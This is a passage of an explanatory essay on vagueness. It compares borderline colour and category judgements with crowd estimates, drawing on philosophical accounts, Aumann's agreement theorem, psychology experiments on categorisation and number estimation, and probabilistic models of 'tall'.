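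One of Black's examples shows the same weakness. He contrasts "The hall was half full" with the claim that there were exactly half as many people as seats. In a hall with 200 seats, the arrival of a 101st person makes the exact claim false but not the vague one. Yet people who glance in from the door will probably agree that the hall is half full and differ over whether it holds exactly 100 people. Their answers would make the exact claim look vaguer. Bertil Rolf's *Black and Hempel on vagueness* (1980) concluded that vagueness cannot be defined in terms of behaviour at all.

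### May competent speakers go either way?

Several philosophers hold that Ann and Bob can disagree about the patch without either misusing the word or misjudging the colour. Égré calls this permissible disagreement and cites Wright and Raffman for it. Stewart Shapiro similarly holds, in *Vagueness in Context* (2006), that the meaning of a vague word and the facts about a borderline case sometimes leave a competent speaker free to apply the word or not.

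People who misjudge a crowd may also be blameless. If Bob looked carefully and estimated 9,500, it was reasonable for him to say that there were fewer than 10,000 people in the stadium. But there were 10,300, so what he said was false. Good reasons on both sides are not enough for permissible disagreement, which also requires that neither speaker has got anything wrong.

The two speakers cannot both simply be right, because the patch would then be red and not red. Shapiro avoids this contradiction by tying verdicts to a conversation. Before anyone has spoken, either answer is open. Once Ann and Bob agree that the patch is red, their agreement goes on the conversational record, and while it stays there neither of them may call a barely different patch "not red". Shapiro imagines a group that has to agree on a verdict for each man in a long row, from the completely bald to those with full heads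 of hair. At some point the group will stop saying "bald", and it will then also withdraw its verdicts on the last few men it called bald, so that the record never contains opposite verdicts on neighbours.

Spectators could also agree to say that there are 10,000 people in a stadium, but their agreement wouldn't change how many people are there.

Some philosophers say that nobody ever has to classify a case as borderline. According to Sorensen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases, and Raffman reports that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Opponents reply that recognising borderline cases is part of knowing what some words mean. For example, a pupil who takes "noonish" to mean "within ten minutes of noon" has not learned what "-ish" does.

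### Spelling and seaworthiness

Sorensen rejects the idea that competent speakers may go either way on a borderline case. He compares borderline cases with words that have two correct spellings. A professor who writes "judgment" and learns that "judgement" is also correct remains as sure as ever of his own spelling, and he can say in one sentence that both are correct. But if a ferry owner learns that her boat is a borderline case of "seaworthy", Sorensen thinks she must concede that she does not know it is seaworthy, and she may no longer believe that it is. Her loss of confidence would make no sense if she had learned only that speakers may describe the boat either way.

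Learning that a word is ambiguous need not weaken a belief. Someone who believes that all bachelors are men can learn that "bachelor" also means a kind of male seal and keep the belief. But a South African girl who believes that no elephant can be domesticated will lose some confidence when she hears that Asia has a different species, because "elephant" is more general than she thought. Sorensen concludes that vagueness is more like generality than ambiguity in this respect.

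A defender of permissible disagreement can answer part of this. The professor can accept both spellings at once, whereas nobody can sensibly say that the patch is both red and not red. But permission to choose either of two options need not be permission to choose both. A diner offered soup or salad, for example, may have to pick one. Shapiro's conversational record also resembles the professor's rule that students must keep to one spelling throughout an essay.

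The loss of confidence is harder to explain away. The ferry owner may have learned something about the hull as well as about the word, so someone like Ann, who already knows the patch's exact colour, is a fairer test. If she learns only that the patch is a borderline case of "red", she will probably call it "reddish" instead, though perhaps just to avoid giving a listener the wrong idea of the colour. Wright gives the more radical answer that if there are no definite borderline cases, nobody is in a position to tell her that the patch is one.

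Sorensen could be right about Ann even if "red" has no hidden cut-off. A supervaluationist would also tell her to stop asserting the sentence because, on that view, it is neither true nor false.

### Telling someone about Feynman, or about "tall"

Even if Ann and Bob know everything about the patch, they might still have something to tell each other. The linguist Chris Barker explained how in *The Dynamics of Vagueness* (2002), using the sentence "Feynman is tall". Someone who knows roughly what counts as tall in the area but has never seen Feynman learns something about his height from this sentence. Suppose instead that a newcomer at a party asks what counts as tall around here, and her host points to Feynman and says the same words. She can already see how tall he is, so she learns that the local standard for "tall" is no higher than his height.

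Barker explains both uses with one rule. He represents what people take for granted in a conversation as a set of possibilities, each of which combines a way the world might be with a standard for "tall". When they accept "Feynman is tall", they rule out every possibility in which his height is below the standard. If the standard is known to be 183 cm, Feynman is at least 183 cm tall in all the remaining possibilities. If instead his height is known to be 183 cm, the standard is at most 183 cm in all of them. The supervisor in MacFarlane's apple-sorting plant, who calls an apple large when its size is already visible, uses "large" the way the host uses "tall".

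"The stadium holds at least 10,000 people" has no such use among people who understand it, because groups don't draw their own lines for "at least 10,000" as they do for "tall". Someone learning English numerals might work out the meaning of "ten thousand" from the sentence, but the newcomer at the party already knew the word "tall" and still had to learn where the group drew the line.

### Arguing about how to use a word

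If the host says that Feynman is tall and another guest denies it, they may be disagreeing about what the standard for "tall" should be. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers use a word to argue about how it should be used. They discuss an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. The speakers agree about the horse's speed, strength and victories but disagree about whether "athlete" should cover animals. This matters if, for example, they are listing the century's greatest athletes.

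Plunkett and Sundell argue that two people can disagree even if they mean different things by a word. In their view, people disagree when they accept things that conflict, whether or not those things are what they literally say. So Ann and Bob can have different cut-offs for "red", both speak truly by their own cut-offs, and still disagree, because each wants the other to adopt a different one.

This helps explain how the shoppers differ from Ann and Bob, even though the shoppers' sentences about "my limit" had the same form as Ann and Bob's sentences about the patch. The shoppers do not feel that they contradict each other, since neither wants the other to adopt the same limit. But people do want to share a standard for "red", if only so that one can send another to fetch the red tin.

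An objection to this account is that most people who argue about a patch or a horse would say they are arguing about the patch or the horse, not about English. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers need not be aware of what kind of dispute they are having. That may be true of the dispute about Secretariat, where the list gives everybody a reason to care about the word. The reply is less convincing for two people who disagree about a patch of paint and have no use for an answer.

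Someone can still be wrong in a metalinguistic negotiation. If a harbour authority argues about whether a borderline ferry is "seaworthy", a member who favours a loose standard may have overlooked how many passengers would drown. That member is mistaken about how the authority should use the word, rather than about the ferry. A dispute over the size of a crowd can also become one about usage, if the parties find they haven't agreed whether to count the players and staff. Once they settle that, any remaining disagreement is about the number.

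### Three tests for a vague sentence

Linguists have looked for signs of vagueness in what speakers can naturally say once they know the facts. *Distinguishing Homogeneity from Vagueness* (2021) proposes three tests to separate vague sentences from plural ones such as "The books on the table were written by Shakespeare". If Shakespeare wrote six of the ten books and Molière wrote four, neither that sentence nor its negation, "The books on the table weren't written by Shakespeare", seems true or false. Linguists call this homogeneity.

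In the disagreement test, we ask whether two speakers who both know the relevant facts can still argue. Two people who have read that James is exactly 1.79 m tall can disagree about whether he is tall for a British man, and one of them can add that many people would be inclined to say he is. The same exchange about the ten books sounds mad. So does an argument between two spectators about whether there are at least 10,000 people in the stadium when both have read 9,640 on the turnstiles. Ann and Bob, however, can argue naturally about "red" even though both have read the spectrometer.

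The epistemic test adds an expression of certainty to a sentence, such as "definitely" or "it is uncontroversial that". If James is 1.79 m tall, "James is tall" seems neither true nor false, but "James is definitely tall" seems false. "The patch is red" follows the same pattern as the sentence about James. Adding "definitely" to the sentence about the books changes nothing. "The stadium holds at least 10,000 people" is plainly false of a crowd known to number 9,640, and it stays false with "definitely" added.

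In the "I'm not sure" test, a speaker claims to be unsure and then states the exact facts. It is fine to say "I'm not sure whether James is tall. All I can tell you is that he is exactly 1.79 m." Ann could say the same about the patch and its position on the scale. But it would be bizarre to say "I'm not sure whether the stadium holds at least 10,000 people. All I can tell you is that there are exactly 9,640." This sounds odd because of the wording, not because it is about a crowd. According to *Distinguishing Homogeneity from Vagueness*, it is natural to be unsure whether "a lot of people" came to a PhD defence while knowing that exactly 30 did.

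All three tests depend on the speakers' knowing the facts, as a comparison with a crowd judged by eye makes clear.

| | Patch, position known | Crowd, number known | Crowd judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people naturally go on disagreeing? | yes | no | yes |
| Can "definitely" turn an unclear claim into one that people reject? | yes | no | yes |
| Is "I'm not sure whether …" natural? | yes | no | yes |

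"Definitely" has this effect on the crowd judged by eye because, according to the paper, it is a general marker of certainty. We can say that 11 is definitely prime, although "prime" is not vague. Spectators who have only glanced round the stands will therefore reject "It definitely holds at least 10,000" even if it does hold that many.

The "I'm not sure" test can also give the wrong result even when the speaker has the exact facts. A steward who has not done the arithmetic can naturally say, "I'm not sure whether the number of spectators is prime. All I can tell you is that it is exactly 10,301." This does not make "prime" vague. The disagreement test gives the right result here, since it would be absurd to defend the claim that 10,301 is prime by saying that many people would be inclined to call it prime.

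An epistemicist can accept all these verdicts. On that view, people who know James's height still do not know where "tall" begins, so they still have something to doubt and argue about. The tests show that something remains open after the count or the measurement, but we need a theory of vagueness to explain what it is.

### Agreeing to disagree

The speakers in these tests share all the relevant facts. Aumann's theorem applies even when people have different evidence. It shows that if two people start with the same prior and update correctly on their evidence, they cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to the same claim. Halpern's result about conflicting reports concerned flat assertions, whereas Aumann's also covers people who are only more or less confident.

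Suppose Ann and Bob start out thinking that a stadium is equally likely to hold 9,000, 9,500, 10,500 or 11,000 people. Ann can see whether the north stand is full, which it would be only if there were 11,000 people. Bob can see whether the south stand is empty, which it would be only if there were 9,000. Each knows which stand the other can see. In fact there are 10,500 people, so the north stand is not full and the south stand is not empty.

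| | Numbers Ann leaves open | Her probability of at least 10,000 | Numbers Bob leaves open | His probability of at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they speak | 9,000, 9,500, 10,500 | 1/3 | 9,500, 10,500, 11,000 | 2/3 |
| After they speak | 9,500, 10,500 | 1/2 | 9,500, 10,500 | 1/2 |

When they announce their probabilities at the same time, Ann infers from Bob's 2/3 that the south stand is not empty, and Bob infers from Ann's 1/3 that the north stand is not full. Both then change their probability to 1/2. They now agree, although neither knows whether the crowd reaches 10,000.

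The proof is short:

1. Take the smallest set of possibilities that Ann and Bob commonly know to contain the truth, and call it *K*.
2. Ann's evidence divides *K* into groups of possibilities that she cannot tell apart. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the proposition is *a*, then it is *a* in every one of these groups, and so it is *a* over *K* as a whole.
3. By the same reasoning, if it is common knowledge that Bob's probability is *b*, then it is *b* over *K* as a whole.
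4. Both numbers are the prior probability of the same proposition, given *K*. Ann and Bob have the same prior, so *a* = *b*.

Line 4 fails when the two people interpret the sentence differently, as in Halpern and Kets's logic. Suppose a curtain hides a patch that is equally likely to be at 40, 45, 50 or 55 on the scale from yellow to red. Ann counts patches as red from 48 and Bob from 52. Ann gives "The patch is red" a probability of 1/2, because she would count the patches at 50 and 55 as red. Bob gives it 1/4, because he would count only the one at 55. They have the same prior and the same evidence, and each knows the other's standard. Yet nothing they tell each other will make their probabilities equal, because Ann's is the probability that the patch is at 48 or above and Bob's is the probability that it is at 52 or above.

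It matters whether Ann and Bob realise that they mean different things by "red". Halpern and Kets distinguish two ways of evaluating a claim about another person's beliefs. One uses that person's interpretation of the words, and the other uses the speaker's. If Ann assumes that Bob means the same thing by "red" as she does, his 1/4 will puzzle her. She will think they are talking about a single proposition and that the theorem therefore applies, so she will have to conclude that Bob has other evidence, started from a different prior or made a mistake.

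If epistemicists hold that Ann and Bob share one cut-off for "red", they cannot explain the difference as Halpern and Kets do. The cut-off is then another fact that both are unsure of, like the number of people in the stadium. If Ann and Bob had the same prior about it, openly exchanging opinions should lead them to agree. An epistemicist therefore has to say that people who knowingly keep disagreeing about a borderline patch either started with different priors about the cut-off or are not updating as Aumann assumes.

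People can also keep disagreeing about a crowd for those reasons. Ann may always have trusted her own eyes more than Bob's, while Bob trusted his. So if two people still disagree after discussing a question fully, this does not prove that they mean different things, unless we already know that they had the same prior. We can check more directly by asking about the cases one at a time. If Ann and Bob see the four patches without the curtain, Ann will call two of them red and Bob will call one red. But they will agree on which of four crowds had at least 10,000 people if they see the turnstile figures.

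## Do people treat the two cases differently in experiments?

*The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) compares questions of fact with questions of category membership, such as whether an olive is a fruit. Students judged the same statements on two occasions. Some had to answer "true" or "false", while others could also say that they were unsure. If people can tell which statements they are uncertain about, the third option should make their answers more consistent, because they can answer "unsure" to those statements both times instead of guessing.

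Hampton's earlier threshold model predicts no such improvement for categories. In this model, people judge how similar an olive is to a typical fruit and say "fruit" if the similarity passes a threshold. Both the judged similarity and the threshold vary a little from one occasion to the next. Allowing people to say "unsure" gives them two thresholds instead of one, but each varies as much as the single one did. Hampton and colleagues compare this to a jury, which may find it just as hard to agree whether a case is proved beyond reasonable doubt as to agree which side has the better case.

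In the first experiment, 32 students at City University London judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Fifty were about categories ("An avocado is a fruit"), fifty about general knowledge ("The Uruguayan flag has red in it") and fifty about the students' own lives ("I have worn a grey hat"). Half the students had the third option and were told to choose "true" or "false" only if they were 100% sure.

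People with three options have more ways to change their answers. To make the comparison fair, Hampton and colleagues grouped all answers other than "100% true" together and counted how often students' answers stayed in the same group. They did the same for "100% false" and averaged the two figures.

| Statements | Consistent answers, two options | Consistent answers, three options | "Unsure" answers repeated a week later |
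|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 82% | 81% | 54% |
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| Own life | 88% | 86% | 53% |

The third option, "unsure", made answers more consistent only for general knowledge. Students who were unsure about a category statement had changed their minds a week later in almost half the cases. This was still more consistent than random choice, which would have repeated only about 26% of the first "unsure" answers, because students gave that answer to about 26% of category statements at the second test. People therefore have some idea which category statements are doubtful, but not enough for the third option to help.

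Three further experiments showed the same pattern. In the second, 62 students judged 132 items in six categories, then judged them again two weeks later. Consistency was 83.2% with two options and 83.6% with three, and the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference. In the third, 44 students judged new general knowledge statements together with moral or religious beliefs and personal ambitions. The third option raised consistency from 81% to about 92% for general knowledge, but not for beliefs or ambitions. In the fourth, 40 students chose among four answers, from "100% sure it's true" to "100% sure it's false". They were more consistent about whether they were certain than about whether a statement was true or false when judging general knowledge, but not when judging categories or likes and dislikes.

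Arithmetic could explain part of the improvement. If people choose "100% true" for a random 10% of statements each time, they will still treat 82% of them the same way both times, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Students in the first experiment were unsure about 54% of the general knowledge statements and only 30% of the category statements, so their definite answers about general knowledge were rarer. In the third experiment, however, Hampton and colleagues adjusted for how common each answer was, and the difference between general knowledge and the other topics remained. A remaining weakness, which they acknowledge, is that nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of "facts" or "categories".

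### Why some "unsure" answers last

An epistemicist thinks that we are ignorant of a fact either way. If not knowing whether an olive is a fruit were just like not knowing what is on the Uruguayan flag, we might expect people to recognise their ignorance equally well in both cases. Hampton and colleagues conclude that anyone who explains borderline cases by ignorance must also explain why people seem unaware of their ignorance.

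An epistemicist could answer that people may fail to notice that they lack knowledge because, on Williamson's view, they often do not know whether they know something. They know nearly everything relevant about olives except where "fruit" stops applying, and few people think of that as a fact they have failed to learn.

Hampton and colleagues explain the difference by what people find when they search their memories. Someone who knows nothing about the Uruguayan flag finds nothing relevant, says "unsure", and finds nothing again a week later. Everyone remembers something about olives, such as that they grow on trees and that people rarely eat them for dessert. They have to weigh these considerations, and they may reach a different answer the next time.

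This explanation depends on how much people remember, not on whether the question has an answer. Vagueness has little to do with whether "Once I got oil stains on my new jeans" is true of a given student, but students answered such statements no more consistently when they had the third option. Conversely, Hampton and colleagues expect people who have never heard of euglena, a single-celled organism, to keep answering "unsure" when asked whether it is an animal. They also expect a lasting "unsure" about whether somebody who often wears blue shirts wore one on 11 November 2004.

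They also suggest that the important difference is between objective and more subjective matters. In two unpublished studies they describe, an "unsure" option made answers more consistent about the meanings of unfamiliar words and about events in a short video. The video result fits poorly with the explanation based on memory, since viewers presumably remembered something relevant to many of the statements.

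The two explanations make different predictions about spectators in a stadium. A spectator always has some evidence, because she can see how full the stands are. If having evidence to weigh makes "unsure" answers unstable, hers should be as unstable as answers about olives, but if objective questions produce stable "unsure" answers, hers should be stable. Hampton and colleagues found that people treat obscure facts differently from borderline categories, but they did not test estimates of crowds, so their results don't show that people treat a crowd judged by eye differently from a borderline red patch.

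The experiments are also relevant to higher-order vagueness. Students changed their minds about what was definitely a fruit as often as other students did about what was a fruit. Hampton and colleagues take this as evidence against theories that require the edges of the borderline region to be less vague than the original boundary. Fine's theory with unlimited levels does not require this, but the simpler version with one fixed range of cut-offs does, if it is meant to describe how people judge.

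### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

Hampton and colleagues started from an experiment in *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978). Thirty Princeton undergraduates judged twice, in separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about intermediate items, such as bookends. According to *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they changed their own answers about 22% of the time on intermediate items and less than 3% of the time on the clearest ones, so carelessness cannot explain most of the changes.

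The evidence supports the conclusion that people do not apply words for natural categories by consulting a boundary they all know. It does not establish McCloskey and Glucksberg's stronger conclusion that these categories are fuzzy sets with no clear boundaries. Koriat and Sorka (2015) similarly list disagreement between people, and inconsistency in the same person's judgements, among the findings that challenge the view that categorisation follows rules.

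People can disagree with each other even when each of them answers consistently. In the second experiment by Hampton and colleagues, students who had two options answered that chess is not a sport 58% of the time, yet they gave the same answer both times in 83% of cases. If every student had answered at random with those odds, only about 51% of the answers would have matched. Many students therefore had a fairly settled view of chess that others did not share, like Ann and Bob when their cut-offs for "red" stay at 48 and 52.

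Some of the variation may also come from ignorance about the items. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 data and found that people were more likely to include an item in a category the more typical it was. There were systematic exceptions, and further data showed that unfamiliarity with an item was one factor that distorted its typicality ratings. A person can hesitate over whether a sugar beet is a fruit because she is unsure what counts as a fruit or because she is unsure what a sugar beet is, and a yes-or-no answer does not show which.

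### The gap between "true" and "false"

In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999) tried to identify the source of people's uncertainty more directly. They studied how Italian speakers apply words such as "tall", and compared the lowest height at which people say it is true that a man is tall with the greatest height at which they say it is false. They found a gap between the two heights. Bonini and colleagues, who included the epistemicist Timothy Williamson, took this to support the hypothesis that people treat vagueness as ignorance.

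Ignorance can produce a gap. In Mahtani's basketball example, people know only that the height requirement is 183 cm or 184 cm. If they answer only when they are sure, they will say neither "true" nor "false" to the claim that a 183 cm man meets it.

Other theories predict the same gap. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, explain the rivals with three precisifications of "tall", which begin at 177, 180 and 182 cm. One of the rivals is subvaluationism, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one precisification, and as false if it is false on at least one. Borderline sentences are then both true and false. If we measure heights in whole centimetres, the theories give these results:

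| Theory | Lowest height for "true" | Highest height for "false" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism, if people answer only when sure | 182 | 176 | gap |
| Supervaluationism | 182 | 176 | gap |
| Degree theory, if "true" means degree 1 and "false" means degree 0 | 182 | 176 | gap |
| Subvaluationism | 177 | 181 | overlap |

The gap therefore counts at most against subvaluationism, and even a subvaluationist could say that people avoid calling a sentence "true" when it is also false. Epistemicism predicts a gap only if we also assume that people would rather say nothing than be wrong. An epistemicist who guessed that the cut-off was 180 cm would answer 180 and 179, leaving no gap.

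Bonini and colleagues argued against truth-value gaps on theoretical and empirical grounds. In *On the Psychology of Truth-Gaps*, Alxatib and Pelletier reply that those arguments are flawed and that the same data support a gap theory better. In *Vagueness, logic and use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011) describe several problems with the experiments' methods, and their revised experiments did not produce the same results. The original finding is therefore weak evidence about how people use "tall", regardless of what it would show about cut-offs.

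Adding more answers might not help. Alxatib and Pelletier imagine offering people "true", "false", "other-valued" and "can't tell". People might take "true" to mean "completely true", call only giants completely tall, and put ordinary tall men somewhere in between. Or they might take the third answer to mean "I'm not sure, but maybe someone else could tell". The first reading suggests a degree theory and the second suggests epistemicism, so the choice of answers can itself favour a theory. The same warning applies to Hampton and colleagues, whose middle answer, "Not 100% sure either way", is about certainty and gives people no way to say that neither "true" nor "false" is correct.

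### Colours one step at a time

Unlike a sorites series, the height and category studies don't take people gradually from one case to the next. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, showed people coloured squares between green and blue, or between yellow and orange, in order. They tested whether people keep using the colour word they started with for longer, an effect called hysteresis. Someone going from green to blue would then call some squares "green" that she would call "blue" on the way back.

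They found that people instead tended to switch early, as if each new square contrasted with those before it. Suppose the squares run from green at 0 to blue at 100, and a person switches to "blue" at 48 on the way up and to "green" at 52 on the way down. She will call the square at 50 "blue" when she comes from green and "green" when she comes from blue. The effect appeared both when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about one.

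This fits Halpern's claim that a person's switching point depends on her state and can vary between occasions. It fits less well with the natural idea that people who have judged one square are reluctant to judge the next one differently. Shapiro's rules for conversations might lead us to expect people to stick with their earlier verdict, but those rules govern what a group may say after agreeing, not what one person reports about a square.

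The switch could also come from a change in either perception or word use. After a run of green squares, the next square may look bluer than it would on its own, or the person may become more willing to call the same appearance "blue".

*Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* draws a stronger conclusion from order effects. It argues that colours cannot be physical or otherwise objective if they are the properties that ordinary colour words name, and if those words are vague and people's use of them depends on order in this way. Order effects alone don't establish this, because estimates of number also depend on order, and nobody concludes that the number of dots on a screen is subjective.

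### Estimating hundreds of dots

Laboratory studies of counts mostly use dots instead of people. Yeo, Wilkey and Price (2019), in *Malleability of mappings between Arabic numerals and approximate quantities*, showed 71 undergraduates between 8 and 350 dots at a time and asked how many there were. Each display lasted half a second, to prevent counting. Each student made 270 estimates, 18 for each of 15 numbers. The estimates were wrong by 46% on average, and individual students' averages ranged from 26% to 75%.

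The students also gave different answers when they saw the same number of dots again. For a given number, the standard deviation of a student's estimates was about 31% of the mean of those estimates. A student whose estimates for 200 dots averaged 150 would therefore often give answers from about 100 to 200. If asked "Are there at least 150?" several times, she would repeatedly contradict herself, much as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did about bookends.

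Adults usually guess too low when there are many dots. In an earlier experiment by Sullivan and Barner, which Yeo and colleagues describe, average estimates reached only about 220, although the largest displays had 350 dots. In a summary of his laboratory's work written for the Collège de France, Stanislas Dehaene says that a power law relates the estimate to the true number. If the exponent were 0.9, for example, people would take 10 dots for about 8, 100 for about 63 and 1,000 for about 500, so the proportion they missed would grow with the number. Such a curve may not hold for a stadium, where people can use rows, blocks and the known number of seats.

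One labelled example can change all of a person's estimates. Yeo and colleagues describe how Véronique Izard and Dehaene (2008) showed people a set of dots labelled "30" before asking them to estimate others. The label was sometimes false. When the set had 25 dots, later estimates were too high, and when it had 39, they were too low. This happened across the whole range from 9 to 100 dots, not only near 30. People who first saw 25 dots labelled "30" and later saw a correctly labelled 30 lowered their estimates, but people who saw these examples in the opposite order did not change theirs.

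A true hint does not always improve accuracy. Sullivan and Barner told some participants that the largest display would have 375 dots, which was nearly right, and their highest average estimates fell to about 170. Participants who were given the false figure of 750 raised theirs to about 260. Yeo and colleagues gave all their students the figure of 750 after the first round. Individual estimates often changed substantially, but the average error rose from 46% to 50%, and no student realised that the experimenters had lied on purpose.

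Izard and Dehaene think that a labelled example changes how people put numbers into words, but not how they perceive the dots. They suggest that each person divides an inner scale of quantity into segments for the twenties, thirties and so on, and that an example stretches or shifts these segments. On this account, misjudging a crowd looks much like having a personal standard for "red", because two spectators may get the same impression of the crowd's size, yet one may call it "nine thousand" and the other "eleven thousand".

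A person's inner divisions for numbers can be wrong. Someone who has learned to call 25 dots "30" has learned a mistake, which she could discover by counting. But if an experimenter shows Ann an orange patch and calls it "red", and Ann then uses the word more freely, it is unclear whether the experimenter has misled her or taught her how people use the word in the laboratory. If the patch were clearly yellow, we would say the experimenter had misled her. If it were borderline, the experimenter may have taught her the local usage, as Barker's host did with "tall".

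Some questions about colour also have correct answers. Cicchini and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty and prior assumptions rather than innate logarithmic encoding explain nonlinear number-to-space mapping*, asked 90 people to place colour patches on a line that ran through a range of colours. The patches contained visual noise, which made their colours harder to judge. The pattern of errors depended on which end of the range had more noise, and they argue that the same kind of inference from uncertain evidence explains how people place numbers on a line. Each patch had a correct place on the line, so people could be wrong about it, as they can be about the number of dots, whereas Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley asked which colour word applied.

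*Vague judgment* (Égré 2017) combines the two elements in one model. A person forms a noisy impression of a man's height and compares it with her own criterion for "tall". For "clearly tall", she moves the criterion. The model can also represent a spectator judging the size of a crowd, if the criterion stays at 10,000 and only the impression varies.

### What answers cannot show about cut-offs

Yeo and colleagues could calculate an error of 46% because they knew how many dots were on the screen. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley could say where people switched from "green" to "blue", but not how far this was from the right place, because they had no independent record of one. This is a difference in what the experimenters knew, and the participants may have felt equally uncertain in both tasks.

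Unstable answers don't show that there is no boundary, although McCloskey and Glucksberg drew that inference for categories. People also give unstable answers about "at least 150 dots", which has an exact boundary. Stable answers wouldn't prove that a boundary exists either. A whole population could learn to switch from "green" to "blue" at the same square, and we could still ask whether they had found the cut-off or created one.

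People's opinions about their own uncertainty do not settle the matter either. If everyone who hesitated over whether an olive is a fruit said there was no fact about it, epistemicists could reply that people make this mistake because they have no way to discover the cut-off. Epistemicists already hold that most people are wrong about this. If everyone said instead that there must be a hidden answer, a supervaluationist could reply that they had confused "An olive is a fruit or it isn't", which is true on every precisification, with the claim that one of its halves is true.

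An epistemicist and a supervaluationist could both know how every English speaker would classify every olive, on every occasion and in every order, and still disagree about whether this usage fixes a single cut-off for "fruit". So experiments on usage may not settle the question, even though what people say helps to determine what "fruit" means and does not help to determine the number of dots.

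## What happens when one statement has both sources?

People who call a woman tall have seldom measured her, and they rarely have an exact cut-off for "tall" in mind. They can be unsure how tall she is and also how much height the word requires. Égré's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that semantic and epistemic factors together give the best account of such words. His example is the sentence "Safia is tall". To judge it, he writes, people typically use a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of a height for Safia and a threshold for "tall". (Writers on these models call the cut-off a threshold.)

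### Measuring Safia

Suppose a colleague who has seen Safia across a room estimates her height at 178 cm. The colleague's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 cm. For the threshold, we can use the bell curve from Égré's entry, centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. We also assume that her height and the threshold are independent, so learning one gives us no information about the other.

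Safia is tall if her height minus the threshold is more than zero. This difference averages 178 − 180 = −2 cm. Her height and the threshold are independent, so their variances add, and the difference has a variance of 4² + 5² = 41 and a standard deviation of about 6.4 cm. The probability that the difference is more than zero is about 0.38. For "Safia is taller than 180 cm", the threshold is fixed, so only the 4 cm of uncertainty about her height remains, and the probability is about 0.31.

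Now somebody measures her.

| Result of the measurement | Probability that she is tall | Probability that she is taller than 180 cm |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 170 cm | 0.02 | 0 |
| 174 cm | 0.12 | 0 |
| 178 cm | 0.34 | 0 |
| 182 cm | 0.66 | 1 |
| 186 cm | 0.88 | 1 |

Measuring her settles the precise sentence, whatever the result. A result of 178 cm hardly changes the probability that she is tall, because most of the colleague's uncertainty came from the word "tall". But a result of 170 cm would almost settle whether she is tall.

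Like Smith's expected truth values, the figure of 0.38 does not by itself show how much a measurement could change it.

Height and threshold are not always independent. If the colleague learns that Safia plays professional basketball, she will expect Safia to be taller, but she may also compare her with other players, which raises the threshold. The curve for the threshold also depends on who is judging, because people's own height partly influences their standards for "tall".

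### What a listener learns from "Safia is tall"

The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman published a model in 2017 of how a listener interprets such a sentence. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, compare it in detail with their own. It has four steps:

1. The listener starts with probabilities for the possible heights and the possible thresholds.
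2. She imagines a literal listener who knows the threshold. On hearing "tall", this literal listener rules out every height below the threshold and keeps the others in proportion.
3. She imagines a speaker who knows Safia's height and is talking to that literal listener. The more probable a message would make the true height, the more likely the speaker is to choose it.
4. The real listener knows neither the height nor the threshold. She multiplies the starting probability of each combination by the probability that the speaker would then have said "tall", and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

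Suppose Safia's height is 170, 180 or 190 cm, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The threshold is equally likely to be any of these heights. The speaker either says "Safia is tall" or says nothing, and chooses each option in proportion to the probability it would assign to Safia's true height.

If Safia's height and the threshold are both 190 cm, "tall" raises the literal listener's probability for her true height from 1/4 to 1, so the speaker says it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. If the threshold is 170 cm, everybody is tall, so the sentence is no more useful than silence and the speaker says it with probability 0.5. If the threshold is 180 cm and Safia is at least that tall, the probability is about 0.57. The table gives the listener's probabilities, with a simpler calculation in the third column for comparison.

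| Safia's height | Before the sentence | After it, ignoring the speaker's choice | After it, with all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 180 cm | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 190 cm | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.415 |

In the simpler calculation, the listener multiplies the starting probability of each height by the probability that the threshold is at or below that height. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, use this rule to prove that "tall" makes greater heights more probable relative to smaller ones, whatever probabilities the listener starts with. This happens because a greater height meets more of the possible thresholds. Reasoning about the speaker strengthens the effect here, because a speaker has more reason to say "tall" when the threshold is high and the word rules out more heights.

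The listener also learns about the word "tall". Under the simpler rule, hearing a reliable person call Safia tall raises her colleague's average estimate of Safia's height from 178 to about 180.5 cm and lowers the colleague's average estimate of the threshold from 180 to about 176 cm. From "Safia is taller than 180 cm", the colleague would have learned more about the height, raising the estimate to about 182.6 cm, and nothing about "tall". If the colleague had already measured Safia at 178 cm, she would learn only about the threshold from "Safia is tall", and her average estimate of it would fall to about 174.7 cm. Barker's two uses of "Feynman is tall" are the limiting cases, in which the listener already knows either the standard or the height.

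In Lassiter and Goodman's model, the speaker knows the exact height, so only the listener has both kinds of uncertainty. Égré and colleagues study speakers who are also unsure of the facts.

### "Around 70"

This example develops Williamson's case of a crowd that nobody can count by eye. After a party of 77 people, somebody asks a guest how many came. She is certain that there were at least 40 and at most 100. She thinks 70 is the most likely number and is 80% confident that there were between 60 and 80.

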